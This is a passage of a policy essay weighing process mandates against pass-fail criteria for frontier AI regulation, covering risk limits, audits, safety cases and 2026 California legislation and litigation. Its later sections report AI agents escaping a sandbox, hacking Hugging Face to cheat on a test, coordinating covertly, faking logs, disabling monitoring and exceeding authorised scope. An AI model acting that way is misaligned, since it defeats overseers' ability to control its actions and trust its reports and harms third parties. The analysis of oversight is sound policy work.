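| FRONTIER Act | Harm in relation to benefit | In words |
| Chinese national standard | Score on an output test | At least 90 percent |

### Aviation and nuclear power

Other industries use numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Federal Aviation Administration guidance that Koessler and colleagues cite.

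No manufacturer can check this limit by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has three separate control channels and needs only one of them, and each channel has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure a single channel's failure rate in a reasonable time, so the calculation rests on evidence, but it also assumes independence. If one software fault could disable all three channels once in ten million hours, the aircraft's failure rate would be a hundred times the limit.

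In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, regulators commonly require the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Engineers estimate a nuclear plant's risk in stages. An important intermediate figure is the *core-damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year of operation in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. As an invented example, suppose the normal cooling fails once in 100 years, the emergency pumps fail on 1 in 100 of those occasions, and the last backup then fails 1 time in 10. The core-damage frequency is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 per year. If 1 in 10 such accidents releases radiation, and a release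 has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a particular neighbour, that neighbour's risk is one in 100 million per year, a hundred times lower than the "broadly acceptable" level.

American nuclear regulators use their safety goals less directly, to help decide whether to impose new requirements on all plants. This precedent therefore supports using a risk limit to write rules more than to pass or fail a single plant.

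These calculations depend on records of how often parts fail. AI has few comparable records, although the number is growing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Incidents like this help analysts estimate how often a model escapes, but are much less useful for estimating how often an escape would kill people.

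The calculations also depend on knowing how the parts fit together. Engineers know which valve supplies which pump, but nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates. Backups also help less, because a prompt that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies checking its work. And pumps fail by accident, but a criminal who wants to misuse a model will look for its weakest point.

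Aviation and nuclear regulators also know who operates the machine and can hold that operator to the conditions assumed in the calculation. California's and New York's frontier laws don't license developers. This is the easiest gap to close by legislation. The Sanders and Casar bill would require a federal charter for companies that build advanced AI. Licensing would help less with open-weight models, because people outside the licensed company can run them.

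### Whether a rough limit is better than none

Koessler and colleagues treat unreliable estimates as the main objection to risk thresholds. There are few past disasters to learn from, and an estimate needs both developers' knowledge of their models and governments' intelligence about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure.

Supporters of pass-fail criteria reply that a company already makes this decision whenever it releases a frontier model, because it accepts some probability of disaster on everyone's behalf, usually without stating a figure. If the state declines to set a limit because the number would be rough, the company's unstated limit still applies, and it is no more precise. Outsiders can at least criticise a public number and press for a better one.

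Regulators in other industries have managed with rough numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Few regulators seem to have derived their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, and most apparently copied them from another industry or country. Regulators also revise their limits. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which was simpler and about as strict.

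This is a good argument for publishing a limit, but a weaker one for letting the limit alone decide whether a model is released. Suppose the law allows a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and competent experts put a model's risk anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a million. The company can pass by hiring the experts with the lowest estimates, while a more candid competitor with an equally safe model would fail. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several people to make the result harder to manipulate in this way. For a biological attack, one expert would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others would assess the later steps, up to releasing the weapon.

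They therefore do not propose a strict pass mark based on risk. For now, they want companies to set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could be required to run further tests or to notify the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. They would give risk thresholds more weight as risk estimates improved. A state that wanted an enforceable number today would have to set it for a capability that testers can measure, such as the share of attempts in which a model breaks into a particular network. It would also have to accept that the link between that share and actual deaths or damage is partly guesswork.

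## The case for combining the two

A process mandate usually lets the developer decide how much danger is acceptable, and a pass-fail criterion written today would rest partly on guesswork. Several proposals keep the developer's duty to search for dangers but give someone else the final judgement. Some would give that judgement to a regulator that writes stricter rules as it learns, and others to licensed private bodies or to a reviewer who can reject the developer's safety argument.

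### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles and making them more specific later. The plan depends on governments closely monitoring how developers follow the principles in the meantime, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

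For cyberattacks, the law might first require developers to keep the risk acceptable, while the regulator studies how each company tests for it. After two years, the regulator might conclude that attacks on simulated networks reveal more than written questions do, and require every company to run a network test. This requirement would still be a process mandate. Once many models have taken the same test, and the regulator has seen which of them criminals used successfully, it could add a maximum score. Schuett and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on adding one.

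Starting with principles and writing rules later depends on close oversight at the start. California began with principles, but its regulators see little beyond published frameworks, summaries and incident reports. The EU's AI Office is better placed to write rules later because it receives the developers' evaluation results.

Someone also has to decide when practice is mature enough for a rule. Companies that have built their compliance around a flexible duty will have reasons to argue that it isn't yet. A legislature could counter this with a deadline, for example by requiring the regulator to propose a common test within three years or explain publicly why it can't.

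### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have the government decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators to secure them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would design the tests and compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences.

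The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A developer that didn't fear such lawsuits would have little reason to join.

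Both versions let the tests change without new legislation. A private verifier that finds a better way to simulate a hospital's network can start using it the following month.

Competition between verifiers could also make the tests easier to pass. Under a hypothetical state rule, no model may break into a hospital network unaided in more than 30 percent of attempts. One verifier might build a poorly defended network, where a model gets in 42 percent of the time and fails. Another might add an alert security team, so that the same model gets in 15 percent of the time and passes. The developer would then have a reason to hire the second verifier.

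The threat of losing their licences should discourage verifiers from using lenient tests, but the government first has to notice that the tests are lenient. For self-driving cars, it could compare the crash rates of cars approved by each verifier. With frontier AI, there may be no catastrophes to count, so the government would have to examine the tests themselves, perhaps by running every verifier's test on the same model and comparing the scores. That would require much of the expertise that private regulators were hired to provide because the government lacked it.

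### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil installations. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A reviewer then looks for weak points and accepts or rejects the whole argument.

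This example uses the hacking model again, with invented figures. The developer claims that releasing the model will lead to few successful attacks on hospitals. It expects 1,000 criminals a year to try. Its safeguards stop 80 percent of them, its monitoring catches 90 percent of the rest in time, and the model succeeds in 42 percent of the attacks that remain. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.42, or 8.4 a year.

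The reviewer can question every figure. If the monitoring catches only 80 percent, the expected number of attacks doubles to 16.8. The reviewer can also question the multiplication, since criminals skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably also better than average at avoiding the monitoring. A pass mark on the network test alone would cover only the 42 percent figure.

But the reviewer must still decide whether 8.4 attacks a year is too many. Britain's nuclear regulator has published risk figures for judging a safety case. Reviewers of frontier AI have no official figures like these, so two competent reviewers could agree on every number in a safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

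The reviewer must also be willing to say no. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He also criticised the company hired as independent adviser for approving work it should have rejected.

The Model Report under the EU Code already resembles a safety case, but the company doesn't need a reviewer to accept it before release.

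### California's audit laws

California has adopted part of the regulatory-market design. Newsom signed two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of their authors, said at the signing that the state couldn't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

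From 1 January 2029, as Mondaq explains, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign to the audit anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

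The audit report must describe the audit's limits, what the company should fix, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. A company could set a lenient danger threshold, follow it, and still get a good report.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary credential called "independent verification organisation". An applicant must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Once credentialed, it must report each year on its standards, its methods and the funding sources that bear on its independence.

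Neither law requires developers to get an audit. The main incentive is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's having been audited under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This offers developers much less than the protection Ball proposed, and Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear.

The laws also don't specify which standards auditors should use. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary standards, according to a statement from the legislators behind the bills in EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. According to the bill's digest on the website of the news organisation CalMatters, the agency would instead convene working groups to gather views on which standards to use.

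Those groups may well choose existing standards. SB 813 tells the agency to limit duplicate work by letting companies reuse suitable audits, after a check for gaps. Mondaq gives ISO 42001 as an example of a framework that might qualify. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so an audit under it examines the company's management and sets no limit on what a model can do.

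### The recommendations of November 2026

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward and asked for stronger proposals. Some of these ideas had been in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm about AI.

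In his executive order, Governor Newsom asked whether frontier developers should have to host a verification organisation inside their laboratories, and whether an outside body should verify their frameworks and risk assessments. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that this verification would follow standards "deemed adequate by an independent verification organization", so a private body would decide whether the standards were good enough.

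The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would have the state make that decision by setting the baseline standards for mandatory independent tests. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, which divides the work much as *Regulatory Markets* does. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

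Neither the summary of the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) nor the longer list by CalMatters includes a pass mark, such as a test score, a capability level or a probability of disaster that a model would have to meet. The most prominent number, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, applies to the company's conduct. The baseline standards would refer to national and international ones. Their drafters could later include a maximum score, or they could describe good testing and leave the verdict to the verifier. The published proposals would give California a much stronger process mandate and leave room for a pass-fail criterion.

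Two of the proposed powers do depend on how dangerous a model is. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and that a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. As under New York's abandoned ban, a developer could follow its own framework fully and still have to withdraw its model. But the power is for emergencies and would not settle whether an ordinary release should go ahead.

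The other power would let the state cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. The state would hold this power in reserve until such work created a material risk of catastrophe, according to AI Special Session's *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, a page by campaigners who want a cap immediately. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials at least one figure to monitor. The proposals don't specify the level at which the cap would apply.

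### The attempt to pass a law in 30 days

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation based on the recommendations and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If they didn't, he expected his successor to get it done "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

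Legislators had not passed it by 1 December, and the timetable made quick passage unlikely. The two-year session ended on 30 November, and every pending bill died. The new legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December, then recess until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explained this timetable in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) and thought a special session in December unlikely. Newsom could call one himself, but he said he needed "partners", apparently meaning the leaders of the two chambers, according to California Political Review's *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?* (2026).

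On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that he didn't name the lawmakers. She mentions two relevant proposals. Senator Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and mandate evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker's would control the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could begin administrative work before any bill passed. Making the standards and tests binding on developers would still require legislation.

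Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. In November he called Newsom's report "a starting point".

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Mandatory testing would give auditors more work, but it wouldn't by itself remove the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to the California Senate. Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan about the same pressure, saying they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

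These remarks are evidence of a motive but don't show that any auditor has changed a finding. They are credible partly because Saurous was describing a weakness in his own organisation's position. The pressure comes from access as well as fees. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its unreleased models, which the developer can refuse next time.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool would stop a developer from rewarding a particular auditor with money, but the developer might still choose which auditor to admit.

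Newsom's panel suggested that the state assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. CalMatters also reports a proposed surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which would fund public computing facilities, so the panel seems to expect companies to keep paying for audits. That may be tolerable if the state assigns the auditors and the law guarantees them access, because a developer could not then hire a friendlier auditor or shut out a critical one.

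As another protection, a September letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggests that developers admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as their own safety staff. If one group overlooked a serious problem, another might report it. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. In a regulatory market, this would help the state find verifiers whose tests are easy to pass.

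Making audits compulsory has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only for show. Both may be right if the legal minimum is demanding enough.

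### What a reviewer can reject

A reviewer without a threshold can still reject a lot of bad work. It can find that the developer skipped a promised test, gave the model too few attempts or left an alarming result out of its report. It can show that the estimate of 8.4 attacks should have been 16.8. But if the developer did everything properly and the estimate is 16.8, the reviewer needs a threshold to say that the model has failed.

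The limit could come from the developer's own framework, as it does under the EU Code, but then the reviewer can do little if it is too high. A verifier could set the limit instead, but developers would have a reason to prefer verifiers with high limits.

Two bills in Congress would take the final decision away from the developer. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would leave approval to the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act, whose supporter Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September, sets a qualitative limit by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed verifier could fail a model on that basis, but it would have to dispute the developer's estimates of both the benefits and the danger. A laboratory that is good at testing cyber capabilities has no particular skill in forecasting economic growth.

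If the law set a verbal limit on harm alone, such as "no material risk of catastrophe", verifiers would not have to assess the economics. The law could also cover dangers for which nobody has designed a test. But verifiers would interpret "material" differently, and a developer could challenge every refusal.

The state could reduce these disputes by adding numbers for the few dangers it can test. In the hospital example, it might set the line at success in 30 percent of attempts on a network it had approved for all verifiers. A model below the line would go through the ordinary process. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, which the reviewer would have to reject unless the expected number of successful attacks, after safeguards, was below a published figure. Some developers would have to write unnecessary safety cases if the 30 percent line was too low, but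 a dangerous model could still fail the verbal test if the line was too high. The published figure for attacks would be harder to choose, because the state would be deciding how many attacks on hospitals the public must accept in return for having the model.

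## What compliance guarantees

This section sets aside deliberate evasion and assumes that the developer complies honestly. It writes fair test questions, marks the answers correctly, follows its own framework and keeps complete records. What an outsider can then conclude about the model depends on whether the law mandates a process or sets pass-fail criteria.

### Luck near the pass mark

The Chinese output test allows up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. Suppose a model would answer 11 percent of all relevant questions badly, so that it ought to fail. A sample of 1,000 will contain 110 bad answers on average, but the number varies from sample to sample, typically by about ten in either direction. The model passes if the number happens to be 100 or lower. The binomial formula gives the exact probability:

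P(X ≤ 100) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.11^k × 0.89^(1000 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 100, which is about 0.169.

The model therefore passes a single check about 17 percent of the time, or roughly one time in six.

The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation requires two checks, one marked by people and one by software. If the two samples have no questions in common and both sets of marks are correct, the model's chance of passing both is 0.169 × 0.169, or about 3 percent. But two separate draws from the minimum bank of 2,000 questions will share about 500, so a lucky first sample makes a lucky second one more likely. If the model always answers a given question equally well or badly, its chance of passing both rises to about 7 percent.

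The second check also fails more of the models that should pass. The table gives approximate chances for models above and below the limit.

| True share of bad answers | Passes one check | Passes both, with no shared questions | Passes both, with separate draws from 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 36% |
| 11% | 17% | 3% | 7% |
| 12% | 3% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

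A model with exactly 10 percent bad answers meets the standard, but it will probably fail one of the checks. A careful company would therefore aim for well below 10 percent. A model with 12 percent bad answers would rarely pass, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate isn't much above the limit, at least for questions like those in the bank. A larger sample would strengthen that evidence. With 10,000 questions, a model with 11 percent bad answers would pass less than one time in a thousand.

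### Whole categories of failure

The standard averages 31 risks into one score, so a model can do badly on a few risks and still pass, even with a larger sample. Suppose the company's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on each of three risks: promoting terrorism, discrimination by gender and discrimination by age. The model answers all 150 of these badly and the other 1,850 perfectly. Its score over the whole bank is 1,850/2,000, or 92.5 percent. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 75 bad answers, so the model is almost certain to pass.

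The refusal tests would catch some models like this. The bank of questions that a model must refuse has at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If the bank has 500 questions and the model answers all 20 on each of three risks, it refuses only 88 percent of the bank and fails the 95 percent requirement. If it answers all 20 on only one risk, it refuses 96 percent and would probably pass. The refusal tests also miss a model that refuses openly sexist requests but gives biased answers to ordinary questions about whom to hire.

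The other 14 risks have no refusal test, and the output bank needs only 20 questions on each. A model could fail every question on nine of them and still score 91 percent. One of the 14 is endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in reply to all 20 questions on it would lose one percentage point.

The state could fix this by setting a separate 90 percent minimum for each risk, but it would need a much bigger test. Suppose the sample had 25 questions on each of the 31 risks, and a model gave bad answers to 5 percent of the questions on each. For any one risk, the model would have about a 13 percent chance of giving three or more bad answers, which would put it below 90 percent. Over all 31 risks, it would have a 98 percent chance of failing at least one, even though its true rate of bad answers on every risk was half the allowed rate. For separate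 minimums to work, the state would have to require several hundred questions on each risk, or set minimums only for the few risks that matter most.

### Rare harms

The best possible result on the output test is 1,000 clean answers. A model whose true rate of bad answers is *p* achieves this with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. An outsider who sees a perfect score can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model only just passes, with 100 bad answers, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 11.7 percent.

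For a service that answers a million similar questions a day, 0.3 percent would be 3,000 bad answers a day. That may be tolerable when a bad answer is an offensive remark that one person reads, but not when a single bad answer could help someone kill thousands of people. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million answers without a bad one. Even then, the result would hold only for questions like those in the test, and somebody planning an attack would not ask typical questions.

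The Chinese test can't certify that a model won't cause a rare catastrophe, whatever score the state requires, and the standard doesn't claim that it can. A problem would arise if a legislature used the same format to test for biological weapons or loss of control risks and treated a high percentage as proof of safety.

Capability evaluations are better suited to severe risks because one success can reveal a danger. If a model breaks into a realistic network in three of ten attempts, that is enough to show it can do so. Failures are less informative. If the model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the same level of confidence, and better elicitation might raise that rate. These limits apply whether a European developer writes the test into its own framework or an official writes it into a national standard.

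### Checking the score from outside

A Chinese developer supplies both the questions and the marks behind its model's score. If it publishes the model's weights, outsiders can download the model and test it with their own questions, but without the filters and other controls of the service built around it. Users of the filed service may therefore never see an answer that the downloaded model gives easily.

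This matters less for the 90 percent rule because the rule covers the model's unprocessed output. An outside test of the published weights could be close to the official one if the weights matched the filed version and the test used direct questions on the same 31 risks, in the languages the service supports. If 30 percent of the answers in such a test were bad, that would be good reason to doubt the company's score.

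Many other test results would not contradict the developer's reported 95 percent. A tester might trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, or plant hidden instructions on a web page and see whether an agent obeys them. Neither test resembles the plain questions in Appendix B, so a model could do badly on both even if its developer had reported the 95 percent honestly. An outsider would learn something important about the model's safety from such tests, but little about whether the company complied.

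### What a documented decision shows

A large developer in California that complies with SB 53 has published a framework, followed it, and made no prohibited false statements about catastrophic risk. It has also made a documented decision about its model, which someone with access to the records can check against the developer's own rule.

How much compliance guarantees about a model depends on the rule, which may be lenient. If two developers both comply, that doesn't show which model is more dangerous to release. But where their frameworks use comparable tests, readers can see which developer accepts more risk and criticise it for that.

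Supporters of SB 53 see that information as a large part of the law's purpose, consistent with the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Compliance should therefore leave the state better informed about frontier AI, even if a compliant developer releases a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Compliance with the European Code supports stronger conclusions. A signatory that complies has used state-of-the-art evaluations, added a safety margin and justified to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. That justification can be wrong, but it covers safeguards, security and how people might misuse the model, none of which the Chinese score reflects.

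All of this depends on accurate records, and a developer's honesty may no longer be enough to ensure them. Mission Local reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, they faked parts of their own activity logs. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents altered the evidence, a developer could sincerely but wrongly report that they had all stayed within their limits.

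### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the most important evidence so far about what process mandates achieve. OpenAI was running experimental models through a cybersecurity test with reduced guardrails, assuming the sandbox would contain them. The agents reached the internet without human direction, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. This is OpenAI's account, as reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

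SB 53 was in force and OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework when the break-in happened, but neither prevented it. The break-in doesn't mean OpenAI violated SB 53, because the law sets no standard for how secure a sandbox must be. A developer could accurately describe a weak sandbox, use it as described, and still comply.

The law also did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local explains that the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The duty did not cover the later disclosures about agents at Anthropic and Meta that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

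OpenAI has pointed to a gap in SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. A company facing questions about its monitoring has an interest in saying that the law didn't yet require it. But the proposal is consistent with the state's own reading of the reporting rules, under which hundreds of agents could attack another company without triggering a report.

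No law required a full investigation, so OpenAI could limit the one that took place. It gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access covering 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. An auditor would need to answer those questions to judge whether the company had followed an adequate process.

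Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring, but it is uncertain whether the audit would have come early enough or gone deep enough.

It is even less clear that a pass-fail criterion would have helped. The Chinese standard applies to services for the public, and these were experimental models used inside the company. A maximum score for release would also have applied too late. To prevent this break-in with a fixed test, the state would have had to set one for the sandbox, for example by requiring that a capable model fail to escape in a given number of attempts before the developer ran large experiments there. Rare escapes would raise the same statistical problem as rare bad answers. If no agent escaped in 1,000 trials,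 the chance of escape could still be 0.3 percent per trial, which is high for a company that runs thousands of agents.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If she is right, the events of 2026 are a poor test of what compliance achieves, because the break-in could reflect a weak law, a company that didn't follow it, or both.

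### The release that OpenAI withheld

A second event from 2026 seems to support the case for process mandates. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Process mandates are meant to lead developers to withhold a model when testing reveals a problem, as OpenAI did.

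SB 53 would have required OpenAI to hold back the model only if its framework had promised to do so for such results. Under the EU Code, which OpenAI signed, OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether the risks were acceptable. The law may have helped by ensuring that there were tests and a review of the results.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. By September it had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress were demanding its records, and California's Attorney General was investigating. Another serious incident would have hurt it in court and with customers, regardless of its framework. The decision shows that a developer with a process can stop a release, but a single case is little evidence of how often a legal duty to have the process will produce that result.

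Outsiders will also find it hard to count such cases. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments when they deploy a model, so a developer that withholds a model publishes nothing under that rule, though the state may receive a summary of risks from internal use. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. A law could therefore prevent several dangerous releases while the public record shows only the accidents that happened under it.

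A fixed test of another kind could also easily miss the problem that OpenAI found. A model that exceeds its permissions in one agent task out of 50 could still give acceptable answers to 1,000 chatbot test questions. It could also be no better at hacking than its predecessor, so a capability limit would not stop it. A pass mark would have caught the problem only if officials had already thought to test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope.

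### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control and constant watch. In the weeks before the break-in, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

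The state also alleges that the July break-in was one of many. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident described in the complaint, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

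The caption of the complaint lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaches another statute, so the state could bring SB 53 into the case that way, but it can argue fraud and nuisance without relying on SB 53.

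The older laws suit these facts better in some respects. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, which doesn't require a risk on that scale. On the nuisance claim, the court would weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against its social value. SB 53 has no such balancing test, so OpenAI could lose on the nuisance claim even if it had followed its framework.

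One allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", does resemble a breach of SB 53. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the same facts might support a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under that law. SB 53 would not directly cover separate internal rules. In this suit, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and an order that would change how it tests models.

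OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to a statement quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

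Other developers face similar accusations. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The incidents listed range from unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database to an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

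The cases show that complying with a process mandate does not necessarily protect a company from general law. They also suggest that a published framework could matter outside SB 53. If a company tells the public that it monitors its agents constantly, a court can treat a failure to do so as deception, even where no AI statute required the monitoring. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also another reason to promise little. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's description of the attack as the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. A court that agreed with him could order OpenAI to adopt better safeguards, and its injunction would then set the standard that SB 53 left to the developer.

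### Different laws, different dangers

The two legal forms are hard to compare by their results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face under a process mandate, while more than a thousand Chinese services completed a filing that involves a pass mark. Supporters of fixed scores could cite this as evidence, but a defender of process mandates could reply that the Chinese score covers almost nothing that makes frontier models dangerous.

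Both arguments are weak because the Chinese pass mark covers unacceptable content, while SB 53 and the EU Code deal with severe risks. A qualified rate of 97 percent is not evidence that a Chinese chatbot would stay inside a sandbox. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from one at the UK's AI Security Institute, but that would not have changed its qualified rate. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence of how often OpenAI's chatbot gives discriminatory answers.

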